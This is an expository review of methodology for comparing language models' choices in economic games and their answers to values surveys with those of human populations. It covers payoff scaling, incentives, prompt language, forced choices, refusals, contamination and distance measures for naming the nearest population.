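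The effect of larger prizes can depend on whether the money is real. In 2002, the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury reported lottery experiments in which they multiplied the prizes by up to 90. People became much more cautious when the larger prizes were real, but their choices changed little when the larger prizes were hypothetical.

### Payoffs that a model cannot collect

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* that researchers can't pay a language model and can only describe a payoff and tell the model to pursue it. Of the 12 published experiments they reviewed, four described a hypothetical payment scheme, six did not, and two described one for only some tasks. Results from different studies may therefore be hard to compare with one another, and even harder to compare with people's choices.

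Wang and colleagues tested whether the description of payment affects the choices of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama and Qwen. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two risky assets, or between itself and another player. The value of a point changed from round to round. The researchers scored the choices for consistency. A score of 1 means that all 25 choices could come from someone with a single, stable set of preferences.

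Removing the payment scheme made almost no difference. GPT-4o's score for the asset task fell by 0.004. Multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 lowered Qwen's score from 0.980 to 0.802 for assets and from 0.994 to 0.935 for sharing, but had no comparable effect on most of the models.

These tests don't show whether incentives affect generosity. A model is perfectly consistent whether it keeps every point in every round or gives every point away. If a larger payoff made it switch from keeping them all to giving them all away, its consistency score would not change.

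Wang and colleagues also had the models play dictator and ultimatum games with up to $100, and compared their choices with existing human data. As dictator, GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 in all 100 runs, which was more than people gave on average. As responder, it would accept $1 every time, which was less than people typically demanded. The model doesn't gain or lose money in these games, so its choices may not show generosity or tolerance of unfairness as they would in a person.

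A model's questionnaire answers don't predict its choices well either. In later work, Kovač and colleagues found only weak correlations between models' stated values and their donations of imaginary money. The expense of giving might explain such a gap in a person, but not in a model, which has no money to lose. This adds to earlier evidence that questionnaires and scenario choices can give different profiles of the same model.

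### The same game in different units

In a paper accepted by the journal *Interface Focus*, Han and colleagues studied the size of the payoffs. Each of five models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, listed the penalties for each pair of choices, and instructed the model to minimize its total penalty.

The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000. They combined these scales with five languages, four pairings of personas and ten repetitions, which gave 10,000 pairs of players across the five models. The table shows the penalties at scales 1 and 0.1.

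| Player's choice | Partner's choice | Player's penalty, scale 1 | Player's penalty, scale 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 6 | 0.6 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 10 | 1 |
| B | B | 2 | 0.2 |

Option A is defection. It reduces a player's penalty from 10 to 6 if the partner also chooses A, and from 2 to 0 if the partner chooses B. But if both players choose A, each gets a penalty of 6 instead of the 2 they would each get if both chose B.

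If every penalty is multiplied by a positive number $\lambda$, option A is still better in a single round, because $6\lambda < 10\lambda$ and $0 < 2\lambda$. The total penalty for any sequence of choices over ten rounds is also multiplied by $\lambda$, so every plan keeps its rank. Standard theory therefore predicts the same behaviour at every scale.

The prediction holds only if players care about nothing except the penalties. Suppose a player dislikes betraying a partner as much as she dislikes a penalty of 1. At scale 1, betraying a cooperative partner reduces her penalty by 2 in that round, so she does it. At scale 0.1, it reduces her penalty by only 0.2, so she cooperates. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the interrogation story and the personas, which stay the same while the penalties change, could have effects of this kind.

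All five models changed their behaviour with the scale. The table gives the share of cooperative choices and the difference between each model's highest and lowest rates across the ten scales.

| Model | Scale 0.01 | Scale 1 | Scale 1,000 | Range, all ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.407 | 0.452 | 0.401 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.476 | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.095 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.682 | 0.190 |
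| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.576 | 0.653 | 0.243 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.809 | 0.865 | 0.636 |

Chance alone would produce some range, but when the researchers shuffled the scale labels, they rarely got ranges this large. Even Claude's range had a *p*-value of 0.0025. A dislike of betrayal would make cooperation more common at small scales, which fits Qwen's slight decline but not the large increases for Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano.

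Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at scale 0.01 and the most cooperative at scale 1. If people in country A cooperated 40 percent of the time and people in country B 80 percent, Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano would both be closer to A at scale 0.01 and closer to B at scale 1,000. Claude and Qwen would be closer to A at every scale, and Gemini would always be closer to B. A researcher who used only one scale could not tell which of her results depended on the scale.

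The effect appeared on the first move, before the partner had acted. Grok's first-move cooperation varied by 0.762 across the scales. The number of decimal places doesn't seem to explain the effect, at least for Gemini. Printing a third decimal place changed Gemini's cooperation by about 0.01 at most, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 0.10. Han and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including the rarity of payoffs below 1 in training text and differences in post-training, but the experiment can't separate them.

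### Personas that work backwards

Every player in the study also received one line saying either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. The next table shows the cooperation rate of "cooperative" players minus that of "selfish" ones. A negative number means the "selfish" players cooperated more.

| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.222 | +0.207 |
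| GPT-5.4 Nano | −0.135 | +0.018 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −0.456 | +0.224 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.911 | −0.679 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.441 | −0.303 |

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty is above 1, all five models unexpectedly cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, this effect reversed for Claude and Gemini and roughly disappeared for GPT-5.4 Nano, but it persisted at every scale for Qwen and Grok. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, always cooperated more when told it was cooperative. The paper reports this model separately because its developer marks it as a preview.

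Han and colleagues think the interrogation story may explain the results for Qwen and Grok, because a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. Or the models may sometimes have treated the penalties as rewards. A selfish player who wanted a high number would choose B, which the study counts as cooperation. The researchers checked that they had recorded the payoffs correctly, but this doesn't show that the models understood the game.

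Because of the personas, the cooperation rates are also not default answers. Qwen cooperated 7.2 percent of the time as a "cooperative" player and 79.8 percent as a "selfish" one. Its overall rate of 43.5 percent averages these opposite responses, so it doesn't describe how Qwen played under either persona.

### Language differences without a cultural cause

The models also cooperated at different rates in different languages. At scale 1, Claude cooperated in 69 percent of its choices in Chinese and 44 percent in English, while GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 49 percent in Chinese and 86 percent in English. Language changed the effect of scale as well. Grok's cooperation varied by 0.855 across the scales in English but by 0.381 in Chinese.

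The goal differed between language versions of the prompt, so these figures may not reflect Chinese or American culture. The Arabic and Chinese versions described the numbers as penalties but then instructed the model to maximize its reward. The researchers kept this fault so they could use an earlier project's published prompts unchanged.

The fault matters because B becomes the selfish choice and A the cooperative one if the numbers are treated as rewards. B would then earn 10 instead of 6 against a partner who chose A, and 2 instead of 0 against one who chose B. A model that tried to maximize the numbers in Chinese would choose B out of self-interest, and the study would record it as cooperating.

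The translations word the goal differently, which could explain why Claude seemed so cooperative in Chinese, but not why GPT-5.4 Nano seemed less so. Han and colleagues treat the five languages as five different prompts and say that the differences don't identify a cultural mechanism. Comparing scales within one language is safer, because the goal has the same wording at every scale. The four-condition design for separating language from country would not help until the translations stated the same goal.

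### Simulated members of small-scale societies

Researchers have also used Henrich's field experiments as a standard for judging simulated people. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) built what they call synthetic cultural agents for six groups: the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché, Orma and Yanomami. For each group, a program searched the web for its characteristics and selected relevant passages from the pages it found. A language model turned these passages into a cultural profile, and GPT-3.5 then answered as a representative member of the group.

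The simulated players faced dictator and ultimatum games with a day's wage at stake, as in the field experiments. They said yes or no to every split from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and the researchers repeated each task 100 times. Answers differed significantly between groups. The simulated Machiguenga and Tsimané, whose real counterparts cooperate mainly within the family, were more self-interested than the simulated Aché, who were modeled on a group with strong norms of sharing food.

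González Bonorino and colleagues claim only that the results resemble human behaviour "qualitatively", and present the method as a way to develop hypotheses and pilot experiments before fieldwork. The method is reasonable for that use, but the results are weaker evidence that the model can represent these societies. The profiles describe how each group shares, so a model could put the groups in the right order by giving less whenever a profile mentions less sharing. A web search for the Machiguenga could also return accounts of Henrich's experiments, in which case the model would be repeating the result it was supposed to predict. This problem does not arise for the Yanomami, because nobody had run these games with them, but that also means there are no field data to check the simulation against.

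The study also used GPT-3.5 without a cultural profile as its benchmark for WEIRD societies. This assumes that the model's default resembles those societies, which a comparison between models and people is supposed to test.

Setting the stakes at a day's wage was a good choice because it keeps them in proportion to local incomes. But a herder who gave away half of the money went home with half a day's pay, while the model was only given a description of the money. The 100 repetitions also all used one profile, so they can't be treated as a sample of 100 Orma.

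### Risk in four cities

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared real and simulated choices between lotteries. The real choices came from earlier surveys of people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. For the simulated choices, GPT-4o and o1-mini received each respondent's age, sex, education, income and city, and chose on that person's behalf.

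The researchers summarized the choices with a standard formula for how much a person values a prize of $x$:

$$U(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

Here $r$ is 0 for someone who considers only the average prize and higher for someone more averse to risk. One Sydney lottery offered equal chances of 20 or 0.5, an average of 10.25. Someone with the real Sydney average $r$ of 0.420 would exchange it for a guaranteed 7.3, but someone with GPT-4o's simulated average of 1.387 would exchange it for only 1.7.

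| City | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | – | 0.641 | – |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | – | 0.802 | – |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

The models were more cautious than people everywhere except Hong Kong, where o1-mini was less cautious. Although most respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing had answered in Chinese, the models matched them less closely when prompted in Chinese than in English in all four comparisons. Three of the four changes were small, but GPT-4o's answers for Nanjing moved a long way from the human average.

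Prompting in Chinese made the match worse, as prompting in Russian did in the 11-language study. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because models trained mostly on English miss linguistic and cultural cues in Chinese. The translation could also be a cause, because they wrote the prompt in English and then translated it.

GPT-4o ranked the four cities in the same order as the real respondents did, from Hong Kong as the most cautious to Nanjing as the least. It may have been responding to the lotteries as well as drawing on cultural knowledge, because respondents in the four cities did not all face the same ones. Hong Kong's lotteries had the same probabilities as Sydney's but prizes 100 times larger, while Dhaka and Nanjing each had a different set. The Dhaka sample also consisted entirely of male taxi drivers, so it can't represent the city.

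Under the formula, multiplying every prize by 100 should leave choices unchanged, just as in the prisoner's dilemma. If people become more cautious when large prizes are real, some of the difference between Hong Kong and Sydney may come from the prizes. Song and colleagues describe their human data as "stated preference" surveys, a term for hypothetical choices, but don't say whether respondents could win any money. Giving both models the Sydney lotteries when simulating respondents from all four cities would separate the effect of the city from the effect of the lottery in the simulations, but separating them in people would require new human data.

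### Matching the incentives before naming a population

A mismatch in incentives can change which population is nearest to a model. In this invented example, each number is the average percentage of the money that people give away in a dictator game.

| | Hypothetical money | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 35 | 25 |
| Country B | 45 | 35 |

A model gives away 36 percent of a hypothetical sum, and a researcher compares this with the shares that people give away in countries A and B. Her data from A are on real money, and her data from B are on hypothetical money. The model differs from A by 11 percentage points and from B by 9, so B appears closer. If she had data on hypothetical money from both countries, the differences would be 1 and 9 points, and A would be closer. The first comparison mixed the difference between the countries with the difference between real and hypothetical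 money.

Before naming the human population nearest to a language model, a researcher should match the payoff's wording, its scale and the incentive condition to what the human participants were given. How closely she can match these depends on the human data.

| Human data | What people faced | What to give the model |
|---|---|---|
| Henrich's field experiments | Real money, about a day's wage | The same game with a local day's wage, though the payment can't be real |
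| Global Preferences Survey | Imaginary sums adjusted to local incomes | The survey's own question, with the same local sum |
| Song and colleagues' lotteries | Different prizes in different cities | Each city's own lotteries, and one common set for every city |

The Global Preferences Survey is the closest match for a language model because its respondents also answered questions about money they would never receive. Matching the survey's wording includes keeping its answer format. When Wang and colleagues replaced the open answers in their games with a list of options, 55 percent of the comparisons across models and roles changed significantly.

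Scale needs particular care in cross-cultural work, because translating a game often means changing its currency. Converting dollars to Vietnamese dong multiplies every amount by more than 20,000. If a model then behaves differently in the Vietnamese version, the larger numbers may be the cause. The researcher can check by giving the model the dollar version in Vietnamese and the dong version in English.

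Keeping the currency the same causes a different problem. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether users from 193 countries should accept amounts between $1 and $25 for a one-hour delay. A dollar is a much larger share of a day's income in some countries than in others. All five models set the highest average price for Europeans, and most set the lowest for Africans. Average income explained more than 80 percent of the variation between countries for two of the models, while a measure of national patience from human studies explained less than 30 percent for every model. A researcher who interpreted the prices as estimates of national patience would therefore mostly be measuring national income.

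The wording of the prompt also affected the results here. Mistral Large 3's asking price varied by country under two versions of the prompt, but under a third it was the maximum of $25 for all 193 countries. A researcher should therefore repeat a game with several wordings and scales, including those used with human participants, and name a nearest population only if it is the same in every version.

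Comparing a model's hypothetical choices with people's hypothetical choices is right for a claim about what the model says it would choose. But a company that lets a model bid or negotiate with its customers' money needs to know whether the model spends that money as the customers would. The company should test the model in trials where its decisions spend a small real budget, and compare the results with choices people made with real money.

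## Scoring the comparison and reporting the nearest population

After choosing the countries, fixing the language and matching the incentives, a researcher has to measure how far the model's answers are from people's. Researchers have not agreed on a measure. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave surveys to language models. Sixteen of them named the measure they used for this comparison, and between them they used eight different kinds.

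### Four measures and the claims they support

In this invented example, people answer one question on a ten-point scale. Half of the people in country A answer 1 and the other half answer 9, while everyone in country B answers 6. The model answers 5 on every run. Its agreement with an individual is 1 minus one-tenth of the distance between their answers, much as in the Ghent study.

| Measure | Country A | Country B | Claim it supports |
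|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0 | 1 | The model's average answer is close to the country's average |
| Average agreement with individuals | 0.6 | 0.9 | A random person there would give an answer close to the model's |
| Similarity of answer distributions | 0 | 0 | The model gives each answer about as often as people there do |
| Position on a cultural map | – | – | The model's answers to a fixed set of questions, combined into two scores, fall near the country's |

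Population A is nearest when we compare averages, and population B is nearest when we measure agreement with individuals. Both results are correct. The model's answer equals A's average, although nobody in A would give that answer. If the researcher wants to know whether users will find the model's answer close to their own, she should report B.

Individual agreement favours populations whose members agree with one another. Every fixed answer from 1 to 9 is an average of 4 points away from the people in A, so no model that always gives the same answer can score above 0.6 there. Two random people from A also score 0.6 with each other on average, while two people from B score 1. The model agrees with people in A as well as they agree among themselves, but agrees with people in B slightly less than they agree among themselves. A researcher who uses this measure should report how well each population's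 members agree with one another, next to the model's score.

The third row uses the measure from Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They combined 2,203 questions from Pew Research's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey in a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. They then recorded the probability that one of Anthropic's models gave to each option. The similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

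$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

Here $P_i$ is the model's probability for option $i$, and $Q_i$ is the share of people who chose it. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. It ignores the order of the options, so an answer of 5 is as far from 6 as it is from 9, and the model is equally far from A and B. OpinionQA's measure, which accounts for how far answers would have to move to make the distributions match, gives 0.56 for A and 0.89 for B.

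Ignoring order makes sense for a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy. On that question, the model gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.08 percent of Russians chose it. Across all questions, the model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Its answers stayed closer to Americans' than to Russians' even when the questions were in Russian.

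Asking how a Russian would answer made the model's answers most similar to Russians' overall, but averaging across questions hid some large errors. The model assigned a 73.9 percent probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31 percent of Russians chose.

The measures can also disagree on real data. Libovický put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech, and compared the squared distance between means with a measure of the distance between distributions. Across his test conditions, the two measures correlated at 0.83 for a Mistral model but only 0.28 for Llama 3.

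Libovický also proposed a measure of how answers to different questions are related. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across people in the survey and across runs of the model, and measured how far apart the two sets of correlations were. In its best condition, Mistral's squared distance from Americans' average answers was 0.022, within the range for pairs of Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). But its correlations were 1.62 away from Americans', while those of any two countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. A model can therefore match a country's averages while combining opinions in ways that people there do not.

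### Position on a cultural map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) made the best-known comparison using a map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, and later extended it to GPT-4o. They gave five OpenAI models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. The prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" or used one of nine similar descriptions, although GPT-3 received only the first. They converted the answers to map coordinates the same way as for countries, averaged them over the prompts, and measured the straight-line distance to each of 107 countries and territories.

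On the map, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 4.10 from Jordan. A difference of 0.01 is too small to justify calling the model Finnish rather than Andorran. The difference of almost 4 units is much better evidence that the model is closer to Finland than to Jordan, although the map's questions may not measure the same values in both countries.

When the prompt told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in Finland, its distance from Finland grew from 0.20 to 2.43. With the same instruction for Jordan, its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. A default position near a country therefore does not guarantee that the model can describe the people who live there.

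The map reduces ten answers to two scores, so a model can differ from a country on several questions and still have the same position if the differences cancel out.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the comparison with 12 models and 88 countries. All ten models that they could place were in the self-expression half of the map, as in the original study. The exact positions were much less reliable:

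- GPT-4o was about 0.45 units from the reference position that they took from Tao and colleagues, more than twice its original distance from Finland.
- GPT-4o mini was about 3 units from GPT-4o, although both belong to the same family.
- Making the instructions friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, but moved one of the Qwen models by no more than 0.11.

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad also divided noise by what they call cultural signal. Noise is the standard deviation of the answers across repeated runs plus the standard deviation across 30 prompts, and cultural signal is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. Noise exceeded cultural signal for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 percent). They recommend leaving such questions out of any claim about a model's culture.

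This ratio can support a claim that two models differ, but it can't identify the nearest country, because its denominator is the spread among models. If all 12 models gave almost the same answer, the ratio would be high even if the noise were tiny compared with the difference between Sweden and Jordan. To name a country, a researcher should divide the noise by the spread among countries instead. Dropping every question with a high ratio could also remove useful ones. The question on abortion had the highest median ratio (1.38), and attitudes to abortion differ greatly between countries.

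### Forced choices and missing neutral options

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when researchers make a model choose an answer. It used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice.

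Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the same options without forcing them to choose. Four never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for 75.8 percent of the propositions. Of the 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 95 emphasized that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 contained arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice replaces these replies with opinions the models would not otherwise have given.

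They then tested GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model with ten wordings of the forced question. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than how it "perceives" a proposition, moved it by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording.

The two models also had to take a clear position in longer texts, such as blog posts. In these texts, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice test, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. If the format only added noise, we would expect changes in both directions. More likely, the models tended to agree when choosing an option, or to disagree when writing at length.

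Some researchers still defend the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction across different questionnaires, and limits its conclusions to positions on this test. This defence is reasonable for claims about direction and fits the finding that GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the same quarter, but it doesn't support a precise position. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in realistic uses and making "local rather than global claims", limited to the setting tested.

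Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether format can matter more than country. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions that had answers from 15 countries. They changed the format by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers from different countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the format changes often moved the models' answers by more than this. Khan and colleagues did not report which country was nearest before and after each change, so their results show that format could change the nearest population but not how often it does.

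In another experiment, the models rated pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite ends of one of Hofstede's dimensions. Asking them for reasons first shifted their preference between long-term and short-term letters by 0.770 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shifted their preference on power distance by only 0.015. A format that barely affects the measurement of one value can therefore seriously distort the measurement of another.

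Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality, by having the model compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others when given four options and no neutral one, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that in every comparison. They conclude that the apparent ranking depends on how the question is asked.

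The two results are compatible. Someone who considers two candidates equally good may still pick the same one every time if she has to choose. The forced ranking may reveal a weak tendency, but reporting it as GPT-4o's view of what lives are worth would be misleading. Researchers should run the questions with and without a neutral option, and count neutral answers as results. If the human survey had no neutral option, they need the forced version for the comparison, but should also report how often the model chose neutral when it could.

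Khan and colleagues don't consider cultural comparisons fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register the design in advance, so that they can't pick the format with the most striking result. They also recommend having others try to overturn the findings.

### Other artefacts and how to check for them

The order of the options can by itself make a model's answers resemble a population's. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) shuffled the options and their letters, and found that models favoured certain positions and letters on most survey questions. In larger models, the preference for certain positions was considerably weaker, but the preference for certain letters remained strong. A researcher can't shuffle a ten-point scale without confusing the respondent, but she can reverse it and average the results from the two versions. For unordered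 options, she can rotate the list so that each option appears once in every position.

Models may also stay near the middle of the scale whatever the question. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' scores for different countries were close together and near the middle on nearly all of Hofstede's dimensions. A country whose average is near the middle will then seem to match the model. To check for this, the researcher can add an artificial respondent that always chooses the middle option. If the model is no closer to the country than this respondent, the match is weak evidence about the model's values.

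Refusals are a problem because they are concentrated on certain topics. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model designed for Arabic speakers, refused the question on national pride, so the study could not place either model on the map. In the Ghent study, refusal rates ranged from 0.8 percent for Mistral Large to 20.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, and most of the questions the researchers dropped concerned controversial topics or specific institutions.

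Removing the most contested questions can make countries look more alike and the model look closer to all of them. The researcher should list the refused questions and recalculate the distances between countries without them. Replacing refusals with the scale's midpoint would create answers the model never gave. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also increase noise. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's wording, the question's median noise ratio was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the original.

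Another mistake is to treat repeated runs as a sample of people. Suppose a researcher asks 50 questions 20 times each, which gives her 1,000 answers. If repeated answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho(k-1)}$$

where $n$ is the total number of answers and $k$ is the number of runs per question. With $\rho$ = 0.9, her 1,000 answers are worth about 55. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of runs from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. The researcher would usually learn more by spending the same budget on extra questions, wordings and option orders.

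Finally, a model may have seen the survey during training. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including Schwartz's 40-item one. When the researchers hid the most informative word of an item, the models filled it in correctly 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 percent of the time. When told to choose answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed that score by an average of 0.10 points, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

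These tests show that models are familiar with the questionnaires, but not that they adjust their answers without being asked to. Some of the results may also come from ordinary reading ability. The models nearly always identified the trait an item measured, but a careful reader could often do that without having seen the questionnaire. When the models had to reproduce an item from its number alone, their versions were on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait was.

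The study did not cover the World Values Survey. A researcher who uses that survey can hide words in its questions and in newly written ones, then compare how often the model fills in the missing words correctly in each set. She can also ask the model for the published national results. Memorized results are a particular risk when a prompt names a country, because the model could repeat Sweden's published average without being able to predict what Swedes would say about anything else. The best check is to give new questions to both people and the model.

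### Models outside the human range and ties between populations

Any list of distances has a smallest number, so some population is always nearest. Even a program that answered at random would have a nearest population, probably the one whose answers were spread most evenly over the options. The researcher therefore has to show that the nearest population is close by human standards and clearly closer than the others.

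Khan and colleagues tried to test the first point by telling models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With one prompting method, the models were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. With a prompt optimized on human answers, the ratio was 1.94. The researchers conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a population than a model is.

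The smaller ratio doesn't show that the models' answers are unlike any person's, because GlobalOpinionQA contains only national results. If national averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a question. If individuals' answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 around their own country's average, an ordinary person is about 1.9 times as far from that average as two countries are from each other. Individual variation of this size can't explain the ratio of 6.14.

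A fairer way to test whether the model answers like a possible member of a population is to measure how far each real respondent is from the population's averages and see where a single run of the model falls among those distances. If 99 percent of respondents are closer to the averages, the model is outside the normal human range. For a claim about averages, the researcher can compare the model's distance from its nearest country with the distances between neighbouring countries, as Libovický did. She should also check how answers correlate, since Mistral passed Libovický's test on averages but failed the one on correlations.

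To test for a tie, she can resample the questions, respondents and prompt wordings with replacement and count how often each population is nearest. If Finland is nearest in 52 percent of the resamples and Andorra in 46 percent, she should name both. If a dozen countries are each nearest in some resamples, she can name the region they share or report that the data don't identify a nearest population.

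### A model report

In this invented study, researchers compared a chatbot with people in 24 countries. The report below contains what a reader needs to judge the result.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot's default answers resemble those of some national populations more than others. The study makes no claim about the cause. |
| Unit | Countries. The study did not test language communities or religious groups. |
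| Sample | At least 1,000 adults per country from the World Values Survey. For the chatbot, ten prompt wordings, two option orders and three runs of each, with no country or persona named. |
| Language | English for the chatbot, and the survey's official languages for people. |
| Domains | Religion and family (30 questions), work (12) and trust (8), scored separately. The chatbot refused four questions on abortion and sexuality, which the researchers removed for every country. |
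| Incentives | None for the chatbot or for people's answers. |
| Measure | Average distance between the chatbot's mean answer and each country's, on a scale from 0 to 1. |
| Result | On religion and family, Sweden 0.12, Denmark 0.12, the Netherlands 0.13 and Germany 0.18. An artificial respondent that always chose the middle option was no closer than 0.21 to any country. On work, Germany and Japan tied. On trust, no country stood out. |
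| Uncertainty | In 2,000 repetitions for religion and family, Sweden was nearest in 44 percent, Denmark in 35 percent, the Netherlands in 18 percent and other countries in 3 percent. A typical run was closer to Sweden's averages than 60 percent of Swedish respondents were. |

This study's evidence supports the headline "In English, chatbot's answers on religion and family are closest to those of Swedes, Danes and the Dutch, among 24 countries tested". A newspaper might instead write "Popular chatbot has Swedish values", which the evidence doesn't support.

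The new headline names all three countries because the data can't separate them, and leaves out work and trust because the results there were different. It also avoids saying that the chatbot's culture is Swedish. In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) object that survey statistics don't capture what a group regards as its own culture. Their example is fado, a style of music that Portuguese people enjoy whatever their level of education. A chatbot could match Portugal's average answer on every survey question without knowing anything about fado.
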